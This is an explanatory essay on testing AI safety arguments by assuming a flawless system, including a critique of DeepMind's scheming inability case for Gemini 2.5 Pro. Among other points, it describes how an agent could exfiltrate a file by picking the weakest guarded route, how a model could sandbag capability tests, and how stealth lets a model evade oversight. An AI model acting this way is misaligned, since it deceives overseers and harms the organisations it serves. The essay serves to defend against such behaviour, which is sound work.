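# Testing AI safety arguments against a system that makes no mistakes

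## What it means to assume a system that makes no mistakes, and why

A safety argument for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured set of claims and evidence meant to show that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers call such an argument a safety case. Many safety arguments for AI rest partly on claims about the system's shortcomings, such as that it lacks some skill, that it would make a mistake somewhere in a long plan, or that the controls around it would catch most of what it attempted.

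One way to test a safety argument is to assume that the system makes no mistakes and check which premises still hold. This assumption is a tool for analysis, not a forecast. It separates reasons for safety that depend on the system's weakness from reasons that would remain even without that weakness. Cryptographers similarly design codes on the assumption that a capable opponent will attack them. Researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, have adapted this approach.

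### Safety arguments and restraint

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for one application in one environment. Engineers ordinarily call a system safety-critical if its failure could kill people or do major damage to property, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that frontier AI already meets that definition in some deployments.

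Some safety arguments make numerical claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example for an invented company, RobotCorp, whose AI agent writes product code. The example's top-level claim about harms without human malice is that their probability is below 1 in 20,000. Half of that, 1 in 40,000, is for harms from mistakes, and the other half is for harms from scheming, where the AI covertly pursues a goal of its own. The scheming harms are split again into those that reach people through the agent's code and those that the agent does directly to RobotCorp's systems.

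If the figure for scheming is read as a rate per run, supporting it by testing alone would take about 120,000 runs without a single harm for testers to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 40,000. Even then, the result would apply to later use only if the agent kept behaving as it had in the tests, and a scheming agent is the kind least likely to do so. Assuming a system that makes no mistakes removes one half of the allowance, harm from the agent's own slips, but makes the other half harder to support, because the claim about scheming must now hold against an agent that schemes well.

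Restraint means that a system does not take a harmful action, whatever the reason. The system may lack the skill, have no goal that the harm would serve, or have a goal that a harmless action serves better. A proof of restraint shows that, if its stated premises are true, a system will not take a certain kind of harmful action. The proof covers every case that fits its premises, including untested ones, but gives no assurance where a premise is false.

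### The assumption and its two readings

The flawless-system assumption is that the system carries out any plan it adopts as well as its situation permits. That situation includes the system's information, the computer it runs on and the obstacles in its way, so a flawless system can still fail. When it does, nothing else it could have done in that situation would have given it a better chance of success.

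The closest concept in the alignment literature is an efficient agent. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a reference website about alignment, defines an agent as efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if it never makes an error that you could systematically predict in advance. When such an agent acts, its strategy always does at least as well by its own preferences as the best strategy you can think of. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that they have misjudged the position. Perfect players exist for tic-tac-toe, but Arbital does not claim that one exists for the world at large. The flawless-system assumption is also slightly stronger than efficiency, because it compares the system with the best course available rather than the best course a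 human can think of.

Under this definition, a safety argument that predicts the one strategy a system will try, and shows that it would fail, can be refuted by anyone who can name a better strategy for the system. For example, suppose someone argues that a paperclip maximiser, a stock example of a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would pursue strategy X, and that X is harmless. If another person can think of a strategy Y that yields more paperclips, the argument can no longer rely on X. Either the system will not use X, or one of the two people has misjudged how well X or Y would work.

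Assuming that a system makes no mistakes leaves open what its goal is, so the assumption can be read in two ways. Under the hostile reading, the system may have any goal, including a harmful one. This reading suits arguments about guards, locks and monitors, which are there in case the goal is bad. Under the intended-goal reading, the system has the goal its designers gave it. This suits arguments about the goal itself, such as a claim that a robot will allow its owner to switch it off because that is the best way to do what it was built for.

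### Four things that one may grant

People who describe a system as "perfect" or "unboundedly capable" often conflate several assumptions. At least four are worth distinguishing, because an argument can hold under one and fail under another.

- *Flawless execution* is the assumption defined above. The system makes the best use of what it has.
- *Full knowledge* means that the system also knows every relevant fact. Flawless execution does not imply it. As Arbital puts the distinction, nobody should assume that a superintelligence knows the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. One should only not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high.
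- *Unlimited computation* means that the system can finish any calculation, however long. It could then find a secret key by trying every possible key, which no physical computer could do for a key of ordinary length.
- *Power over every outcome* means that the system can bring about any state of affairs simply by choosing it. No obstacle in the world counts for anything.

Cryptographers are strict about this kind of separation. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell specify what an opponent can do (for example, only listen to messages, or also obtain encryptions of messages it chooses) separately from how much computing power it has. Almost all of the textbook assumes that the opponent can do only a feasible amount of computing, because nobody knows how to prove most modern schemes secure without that limit. Some results about checking proofs do hold against an opponent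 with unlimited computing power.

### From an estimate to a bound

The assumption changes the quantity that a safety argument has to control. Call a rule that says what the system does in each situation it can meet a *policy*, written π. In testing, the system displays some policy, π_test. An ordinary argument estimates the probability of harm under that policy:

P(harm | π_test)

The hostile reading gives no licence to suppose that the system will keep to π_test. Let Π be the set of all policies available to it. The argument must then show that even the worst member of the set stays under some tolerable level ε:

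max over π in Π of P(harm | π) ≤ ε

This is a bound, not an estimate. It is calculated only from the set of policies Π, which depends on the powers granted to the system, and the chance of harm under each policy. It does not take into account how often the system chose each policy in testing.

The intended-goal reading calls for something in between. Let G be the goal, and let Π*(G) be the policies with the highest expected utility for G, meaning the highest average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. The proof must cover all of those policies:

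max over π in Π*(G) of P(harm | π) ≤ ε

A safety argument must show that every best policy is harmless, not just one. Suppose the goal is to fix a customer's software fault as fast as possible, and two policies fix it equally fast, but one also sends the customer a confidential file. A system that pursues the goal without error may follow either policy, so a proof that covers only the harmless one does not show that the system is safe.

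Since Π*(G) is a part of Π, a bound that holds under the hostile reading also holds under the intended-goal reading, but a bound that holds under the intended-goal reading may not hold under the hostile one. A bound for the intended goal also implies nothing about π_test, because a real, imperfect system may follow a policy that is not among the best for any goal.

In an invented example, an AI agent works inside a company that wants to prevent a secret file from leaking. The agent could try to send the file out by web upload, by email, or hidden in a software update. A filter stops 99% of attempts by web upload, another filter stops 95% of attempts by email, and a review stops 60% of attempts by software update. The agent can't send the file by radio because the machine has no transmitter.

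In tests, the agent tries to leak the file in 0.2% of runs and picks one of the three routes at random. An attempt then succeeds with probability (1% + 5% + 40%) / 3, or about 15.3%. Multiplying by 0.2%, the file leaks in about 0.03% of runs, or roughly one in 3,300. If the agent instead has the goal of leaking the file and pursues it without error, it makes an attempt in every run and always hides the file in an update, so it succeeds in 40% of runs.

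The risk has gone up by a factor of about 1,300 for two reasons. The agent's goal has changed, so it now tries in every run instead of one in 500, which multiplies the risk by 500. It also chooses better, picking the weakest route instead of a random one, which multiplies the risk by another 2.6. An evaluator who is confident about the agent's goal but unsure about its skill would therefore need a much smaller correction than the factor of 1,300 suggests.

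The radio route contributes nothing in either case, and this is true under every policy, whatever the agent's goal and however well it chooses. This is the simplest kind of premise that still holds when the agent makes no mistakes.

The other assumptions change the result again. Suppose the three filters fail independently, and whether each one works on a given run depends on facts settled beforehand, such as which version is running.

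| What the agent has | How it proceeds | Chance of a leak per run |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour seen in tests | Tries a random route in 0.2% of runs | 0.03% |
| A hostile goal and flawless execution | Always uses the software update | 40% |
| The same, with full knowledge | Uses whichever route is open on that run | 44% |
| The same, with unlimited computation | Also breaks any guard that relies on a secret key | Up to 100% |
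| The same, with power over every outcome | Transmits by radio without a transmitter | 100% |

Full knowledge adds more than the small gain in a single run suggests, because an agent that can see which guards will fail can wait until a route opens. Over ten runs, the chance that at least one route opens is above 99%, and the agent never has to risk a failed attempt that would give it away. The last line of the table can't be used to judge guards, since every guard fails there. Under a hostile reading, a system with power over every outcome defeats every safety argument, so the exercise can no longer be used to separate good arguments from bad ones.

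The shift from estimate to bound also changes where a developer should spend money. Suppose the tests had instead shown the agent making 95% of its attempts by email, 4% by web upload and 1% by software update. Most of the expected harm would then come from email, so the developer should buy a better email filter. Against an agent that always takes the weakest route, that filter would achieve nothing, and the leak rate would stay at 40% until somebody improved the review of updates. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out this contrast in *Nature plays with dice*, for the defence of physical sites on a limited budget. They found that the best plan against chance concentrates money on the sites where it has the highest impact, while the best plan against an adversary spreads money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. In the example, once the review of updates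 stops 95% of attempts, email is equally weak, and further money has to go to both.

### The cryptographer's opponent

Computer security researchers have long assumed a strong opponent. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham studied protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another. These are hard to get right, even with only about two to five messages, because an opponent may control the network and alter messages at will. Anderson and Needham compared the task to programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They called this Satan's computer, in contrast to the more familiar Murphy's computer, which merely goes wrong. A serious flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen.

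One of their cases shows why a record of ordinary faults is a poor guide. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while the central computer was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card. But it did not link the PIN to the account number, which was also on the card. Without breaking the encryption, a thief with a card-writing machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed in his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. A worn or damaged card would hardly ever produce that combination by accident.

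Katz and Lindell turn the habit into a general form of definition, in which a scheme is secure for a task if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break. They stress that the definition may limit the adversary's abilities but must assume nothing about how it uses them, and they call this the "arbitrary adversary principle". The bound for the hostile reading has the same structure. The specified break is the harm, the specified power fixes the set Π, and taking the maximum over Π avoids any assumption about strategy.

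A security proof can be correct and still fail to protect a real device. Engineers put some encryption schemes with proofs of security on smart cards, and attackers then found that they could recover the secret key by measuring how much electricity the card drew as it worked. The proof had no error, but its definition of security left out this route. In the example of the leaked file, the zero for radio should be doubted for the same reason. It depends on somebody having checked correctly that the machine has no transmitter, and the whole bound depends on the list of routes being complete.

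### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, applied this attitude to the most extreme case. The test in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* is to suppose that an AI suddenly knows all facts and can directly ordain any outcome. If the AI would then bring about a catastrophe, its designers should treat that as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such powers. The AI may stop and wait for its users, and does not have to use the new powers well.

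Yudkowsky argues for the test with an analogy to spaceflight. If NASA engineers found that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and make a rocket's engines explode, they would conclude that the code handles some general case wrongly and that the alignment had merely exposed the error, even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years. Similarly, he argues, a program that would do harm if it knew more or could do more is harmless only because it lacks that knowledge or ability, and its designers could have written a different program.

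For example, programmers might watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and stand ready to press a pause button. This design depends on no gain coming faster than a person can react. The AI could instead detect any new ability itself and pause until a programmer approves its use. Similarly, a list of forbidden plans does not cover options that open up later, whereas a list of permitted plans excludes them until the users add them.

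The test belongs to the first of two lines of defence, so other precautions are still needed. For the first line, designers assume that every external barrier will fail, and build an agent that stays harmless or fails safely no matter what it learns or becomes able to do. For the second, they assume that the first line has failed, and add barriers such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. These should prevent a catastrophe as long as the agent has realistic powers.

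The first line assumes that the program knows everything and controls every outcome, but is otherwise as its designers built it. This is close to the intended-goal reading, with a stronger grant of power. The second is close to the hostile reading, since it allows for a program that has turned against its designers, but without those extreme powers. Neither line requires designers to contain a hostile system that can bring about any outcome, which would be impossible. The rocket analogy is persuasive where a design contains a visible conflict, such as an AI that searches for ways round its own security measures and is expected to find none. It is less persuasive when applied to every design, and some researchers think that most worst-case assumptions make the problem unsolvable.

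### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, divides the worry into three parts. One is whether a proposal is *robust to scaling up*, meaning that it does not rely on the system's power being limited. He suggests checking this by asking what would happen if whatever the AI is optimising for were maximised. A proposal can fail the check because its designers expected the AI to do a task in one particular way, and a more capable AI finds a disastrous way they had not thought of. It can also fail because the designers added restrictions under which the best way to reach the goal had a side effect they liked, and a more capable AI gets round the restrictions.

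*Robustness to scaling down* means that a proposal does not depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant imagines an AI that predicts what humans would approve of and acts only on those predictions. It does only what people would endorse if its predictions are perfect, but if they are somewhat worse, the errors can multiply as one predicted human is stacked on another, until the system in effect pursues a goal that looks random. He thinks no system can keep working when it is scaled down, but designers may be able to make it fail gracefully.

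*Robustness to relative scale* concerns systems made of parts. For example, a system might have a planner that suggests plans and a checker that looks for faults in them. If the planner becomes much more capable than the checker, it may produce plans that exploit the checker's blind spots.

Assuming a flawless system tests for robustness to scaling up, but it can hide failures that appear when the system is scaled down. Under the intended-goal reading, the AI that predicts human approval passes easily because a flawless predictor makes no errors to multiply, even though any version people could build would be imperfect. When a system has several parts, whoever uses the assumption must also decide which parts to treat as flawless. If both the suggester and the checker are assumed flawless, the test won't reveal the weakness that Garrabrant describes.

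In the comments on the omnipotence test, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to that last point, asking whether a design really had to be safe even if one subsystem became omniscient and the others did not. He did not expect large gaps in ability to open up unnoticed, and he thought one could say fairly precisely how small a gap had to be. The reply on Arbital was that a system that becomes unsafe when one part outgrows another should detect the gap and stop. They disagree largely about how likely a large gap is, and assuming flawless execution does not settle that question.

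Garrabrant does not insist on all three kinds of robustness. He writes that strong robustness is hard to get, and that people may have to rely on systems that lack it and take care not to push them too far. He wants them to at least know that they are doing so.

### Reasons for thinking about the worst case

People assume that things will go as badly as possible for different reasons, and those reasons do not all justify the same assumption. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) distinguished several reasons that he thought researchers tended to confuse, and admitted that he had confused two of them himself until a few days earlier.

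The most direct reason to assume flawless execution is that something is optimising against you. In Shlegeris's example, a team of ten clever people checks the actions that an unaligned AI proposes for hidden traps. The AI will probably find something harmful that they miss. Because it does not choose actions at random, this holds even if only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be devastating. To reject the conclusion, someone must show that there is no adversary, that the bad actions do not exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. The same reasoning explains the step in the leaked file example from considering a random route to considering the weakest one.

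This reason shows that the harm depends on how well the system searches, and that rarity does not protect against a good search. But even this reason does not show that any actual system is flawless. Evaluators assume flawless execution when they cannot reliably tell how far short of it the system falls.

A different reason is that most of the possibilities are bad. Some researchers argue that training is more likely to produce a deceptive model than a reliably aligned one, because there are more ways to be deceptive. Shlegeris insists that this is a claim about frequencies. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, does not select models for being harmful. If half of the models it might find were aligned, there would be an even chance of getting an aligned one, however bad the other half were. The right response to a doubter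 is to argue about how common each kind of model is. This reason supports a pessimistic estimate of what training will produce, but not an assumption of the worst case over all policies.

The two reasons can apply to the same project at different times. While training is still selecting a model, the number of dangerous models that could pass matters, so a precaution that removes half of them is worth having. Once a misaligned model exists and is acting, blocking half of its options may achieve very little, because the model can use the other half.

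The next reason is generality, which Shlegeris also explains through cryptography. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately while an eavesdropper read every message between them. They did not believe that somebody was always listening, but a solution to this hard version would work in every easier one, and a failure would teach them that they had to keep eavesdroppers out by some other means. This gives researchers a motive to pose a problem with a flawless opponent. But the motive is convenience in problem-solving, which is no evidence that such an opponent exists, and it would support other pessimistic assumptions just as well. For instance, researchers sometimes assume that they have no tools for inspecting a model's internal workings because they want a method that does not need them.

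Another reason to study bad scenarios is that effort may matter most there. Shlegeris models the chance of success as a logistic curve, an S-shaped function, of the gap between the progress people have made and the difficulty of the problem. The curve's slope at success probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same small advance raises the chance of success some 25 times more in the middle. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios worse than they expect, while someone who thinks it more likely than not should work on scenarios *better* than they expect. Because the direction depends on how likely someone thinks disaster is, this argument cannot be a general ground for assuming a perfect adversary.

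In another practice, which Shlegeris calls "Murphyjitsu", people go through many unlikely failures and prevent them one at a time. For example, a terrorist might join the team that labels training data and poison the data. Shlegeris does not think this is likely, but he can imagine a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If a hundred independent failures each had a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. This is a reason to keep a long checklist, even without assuming an adversary.

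The last item comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. That is a reason to raise an estimate by some amount, but it doesn't help identify which policies a system might follow.

Mary Phuong, another researcher, proposed reducing the list to two questions. The first is when you should expect things to go badly because they actually will. The second is when you should work on the cases where they do. Optimisation against you and a space full of bad options are answers to the first question. Generality and the value of effort are answers to the second, and a person can accept these even if they think the worst case is unlikely.

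Shlegeris's strongest reason, as he states it, assumes an adversary, so it supports the hostile reading. The intended-goal reading needs a different justification, which Garrabrant's check provides. A system that pursues its given goal is still optimising, though not against anybody. If the goal leaves out something that people care about, a better search is more likely to find a course of action that sacrifices it for a small gain on the goal. With the customer's software fault, a mediocre system might never find the option of sending the confidential file. A flawless system told to fix the fault as fast as possible would send the file every time if doing so saved even a minute.

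## The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. This is an inability argument, a safety argument whose main premise is that the system lacks the skill to do the harm. The flawless-system assumption is especially damaging to such arguments because it contradicts that premise.

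The following April, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published a review of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They set out the argument step by step and also found weaknesses unrelated to the assumption.

### Inability among the other kinds of safety argument

Researchers usually sort safety arguments by what keeps the system from doing harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates four categories with the example of keeping a diamond safe from a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (*inability*), because he is in jail (*control*), or because he does not steal (*trustworthiness*). The owner may also trust the head of a security firm who says the diamond is safe (*deference*). For AI, deference means relying on an AI adviser whose judgements about safety are at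 least as reliable as those of human decision-makers.

In this scheme, an inability argument must hold in any realistic setting, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To make the argument, a red team plays the attacker and lists the strategies a system could use to cause the harm. The team then devises safe proxy tasks that any system capable of those strategies could also do, and trains the system to do them. If the system still fails, the developer infers that it could not carry out the strategies either.

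A control argument follows the same steps, but the system is tested with the developer's restrictions, such as monitoring, in place. It assumes that some models and users follow the best strategy available to them, which brings it close to the hostile reading. It still depends on a claim about inability, but only the narrower claim that the system cannot get past these restrictions. Trustworthiness arguments assume the system has the skill to cause harm and depend on how it behaves, so the intended-goal reading suits them better.

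Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue from inability first, and then from control, trustworthiness and deference in turn as systems grew more powerful. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities strong for the confidence they could give, but weak for scalability. They reasoned that a system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of those capabilities.

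### What the argument says, and what the assumption removes

The main claim, as Barrett and colleagues report it, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. The claim rests on two premises, which we can call the threat premise and the test premise.

The threat premise is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to pursue an aim without the people in charge noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of how developers train, deploy and oversee models, together with the ability to use that knowledge in the model's own situation. The test premise is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two. Write H for severe harm, S for stealth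 and A for awareness:

If H, then S and A.

Not S, or not A.

Therefore, not H.

The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on its premises. Google DeepMind supported the test premise with the model's results on proxy tasks. It supported the threat premise with expert opinion about awareness and, for the stealth requirement, a comparison between AI systems and employees. It argued that oversight has historically prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the same level of skill.

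The test premise is false only if the model has both abilities, so the "or" is a stronger safeguard if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose the tests had a 10% chance of missing each ability. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing both would be 1%. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a later paper on the case by Barrett, Bloomfield and four others, points out that both halves of the premise depend on the same method of proxy testing. A flaw in that method could cause both errors, and the chance of missing both abilities could then be as high as 10%.

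The words "even if it was misaligned" already allow for the model having a bad goal, so the hostile reading adds only skill. A flawless system is at least as stealthy as the best human would be in its place, which makes "not S" false by stipulation.

A system that makes no mistakes does not necessarily know everything, so it would still lack awareness if it had no information about its deployment and no way to get any. But the protection would then come from withholding information, which is a control measure and not part of the test's premise. Withholding it from a working model would also be hard. Barrett and colleagues note that the instructions, documents and stored memory a deployed model receives can supply much of what it would otherwise have to infer.

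A flawless system has both abilities, so it meets the threat premise's requirement for causing harm. The appeal to oversight doesn't rule out that harm, because it makes an exception for the most skilled people. The argument therefore fails for any system assumed to be flawless. All of the protection it offered came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's lack of skill, though this doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

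The assumption also undermines the evidence from tests. Barrett and colleagues weighed each test result by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability and no reason to hide it fails 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely if the claim is true, so it is good evidence for the claim. But a capable system with a hostile goal would fail whenever failing helped it get deployed, so a failure would be about equally likely either way and would provide almost no evidence. Researchers call this sandbagging, and one of the reviewers' complaints was that the safety case did not rule it out.

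### What an inability argument is still good for

Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it is so far from having the necessary abilities. Even if a flawless GPT-2 would be dangerous, that is no reason to worry about the real one. When a model is that far from being capable of catastrophe, an argument that it is unable to cause one can be stronger than any argument a developer could make about its motives.

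An inability argument also avoids having to establish those motives. To show that a model is trustworthy, a developer must predict how it will behave in situations that nobody has tested, including rare ones. Showing that it lacks a skill is difficult but ordinary experimental work, in which the developer finds tasks that require the skill and tries to get the model to perform them as well as it can. Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for choosing a clear claim that did not depend on proving alignment, and for being unusually open about the objections to its case.

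Both advantages last only as long as the model lacks the skill. The claim concerns one model in one setting at one time, so readers need to know how long and in which settings it holds. The reviewers found that the safety case was little help with either question.

### The external review

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. It requires an argument with no remaining credible doubts that could change the conclusion. Reviewers record each doubt as a *defeater*, and the case is incomplete until every defeater has been answered or acceptance of the remaining risk has been justified.

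The six first read the case separately so that they would not influence one another. They then checked its logic and evidence, worked out for themselves how an AI inside the company might cause severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment. Google DeepMind clarified the headline claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

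They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, in order to offset the developer's natural bias towards its own conclusion. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google had used it for one or had published it as research. Some of their objections are that the case breaches their chosen method, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to develop. The objections about scope do not depend on their aim, the standard or the method.

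The safety case does not define "severe harm". In other work, Google DeepMind had described it as consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

"Internal deployment" is just as unclear. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes software that billions of people use. A model that helps maintain Android has many more ways to do damage than one that assists a research group.

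The case also does not specify whether the claim covers the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and surrounding software. The reviewers' own description of a deployed system had eleven components, and by their account Google's tests covered one of them.

Given these gaps, the reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model was not reliably stealthy on Google's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness.

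### Severe harm without exceptional skill

The objections so far concern the test premise or the scope of the claim. The reviewers also challenged the threat premise by looking for cases where people did enormous damage without being especially stealthy.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, though the headline of the news report they cite gives an upper estimate, "up to £2.3bn". On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases somebody had access to a powerful system, and the ordinary checks failed.

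Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. One clear case is enough to undermine the safety case's high bar for stealth, because that bar is derived from the universal claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

Both events were accidents, and a schemer, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, has something to hide. That difference does not justify the threshold. How much stealth a harmful change requires depends on how closely anyone examines it, and the CrowdStrike outage shows that a large company's checks can let through a change that stops millions of machines. The reviewers therefore found no good evidence that the change would require the stealth of the most skilled humans. They thought the published sources on awareness had a similar weakness, since these support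 the view that deliberate scheming takes some awareness but do not establish how much.

The argument therefore has a gap even for a fallible model. If severe harm does not require top-level stealth, showing that the model lacks such stealth does not show that it is safe. Assuming a flawless system would not have revealed this gap, because that assumption removes the test premise but leaves the threat premise untouched. It also excludes accidents like CrowdStrike's, since a system that makes no mistakes never sends out a faulty update by accident, so checking a safety argument only against a flawless system misses the harm that a careless one could do.

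### Inability or control

Some of the reviewers were at first unsure which kind of argument the case made. It was presented as an inability argument, but it relied on human oversight to explain why the model would need stealth. Under Clymer and colleagues' definition, an inability argument would also have to hold on an unmonitored server, where the model has nobody to hide from.

Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors go further in their later paper and suggest that it was a control case. When they tried to reuse it for RobotCorp, a robotics company they invented, they found that the claim did not carry over, because a customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight with it. RobotCorp also regarded a loss of $10 million, or a single death, as unacceptable, which is far stricter than a limit of $1 billion.

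They therefore dropped the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on human staff and set a measurable requirement instead. RobotCorp would have to show that its checks stop a stated share of harmful changes by an opponent who writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. The opponent cannot alter the environment in which the checks run or the record that links each piece of code to an approved requirement or change request. This comes much closer to the bound that the hostile reading requires, because it specifies the opponent's powers and does not rely on the opponent making mistakes. It is still only a plan, because the evidence for RobotCorp's checks has not yet been gathered.

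### When the claim expires

Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors within about four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that this limit was informal and not tied to any measurable result. They were more worried because Google DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve many of the abilities it had argued the model lacked. For example, situational awareness helps an agent work on its own, and a chatbot that can model what people believe is more useful in ordinary conversation.

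A simple calculation shows what a stated expiry condition could look like. Let c be a model's score on some scale of dangerous ability, T the score at which the ability becomes dangerous, g the fastest plausible growth in the score per month, and n the number of months until the next test. The claim is safe until then if

c + g × n < T

If T is 100, growth is at most 5 points a month and the next test is four months away, the developer should raise an alarm at a score of 80. If growth doubles, the alarm must drop to 60, and a model that scored 70 no longer qualifies even though it hasn't changed. Better software around a model can also raise its effective score suddenly, without new training. The flawless-system assumption sets the remaining margin, T − c, to zero, in effect testing what protection is left once the claim no longer holds.

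Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, uses alert thresholds of this kind, which are meant to give warning if a model might reach a critical level of ability before the next full assessment. The company reassesses a later version of a model if it has gained abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. When a model crosses an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may respond by changing the threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, but it gives the developer some control over when its own claim expires.

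Under the same policy, a model that reaches none of the listed levels is acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities" needed for serious harm, which is an inability argument. The April 2026 version added a level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google must judge either that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough, which is a control argument, or that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies, which is a trustworthiness argument. This requirement applies to external releases and high-risk internal uses. The September 2025 version described its misalignment levels as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

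Companies that build on another company's model have less control over when it changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that a supplier may update a model without notice, so the safety case no longer describes the system in use. RobotCorp's claim therefore covered only one model version, one set of surrounding software and one set of permissions, for three months. If the model, software or permissions change, the agent may still propose code, but it cannot add code to the product until it has passed the checks again.

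In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that tests strongly suggested current systems were unable to escape to an unmonitored server. By the time of the RobotCorp study, Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors thought that inability arguments would probably soon stop working for the most capable systems, and they recommended removing that branch from RobotCorp's case. They cited the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents had shown in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. One incident with one company's agents doesn't show that every model has these abilities, and a small model may remain incapable for years, but the incident makes it harder for any leading developer to assume that its systems are incapable.

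Some recent claims that a model is unable to cause severe harm rest more on its inconsistency than on a missing skill. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model, had improved on its predecessor in the category that covers AI research and misalignment, but was too inconsistent to reach the critical level. A model that succeeds only some of the time already has part of the skill, so the claim holds only until the model becomes more reliable, which developers are working to achieve.

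## The claim that a long plan will go wrong somewhere

A system can have every skill that a harm requires and still be too inconsistent to carry it out. Serious harm usually takes many steps. According to this argument, if each step can fail, a long harmful plan will almost surely break down somewhere, or somebody will notice it in time.

Experts relied on a version of this claim until recently. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described autonomous cyberattacks as limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", according to the technology news site TechInformed. Researchers had seen agents issue irrelevant commands, lose track of where an operation stood, and fail to recover from simple errors without human help. In April, an AI model completed a long attack sequence on its own in a government test.

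### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a plan has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, and a single failure ruins the plan. If the steps are also independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at the next, then

P(the plan succeeds) = pⁿ

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step plan only about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. A system that makes no mistakes succeeds every time, provided that only its own mistakes could make the plan fail.

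Small reductions in the error rate also remove much of this protection. Halving the per-step error rate in the 50-step plan from 5% to 2.5% raises the chance of success from 8% to 28%, and halving it again raises it to 53%. A developer who sees an agent improve from 95% to just under 99% accuracy per step might think little has changed, even though the plan is now slightly more likely to succeed than fail.

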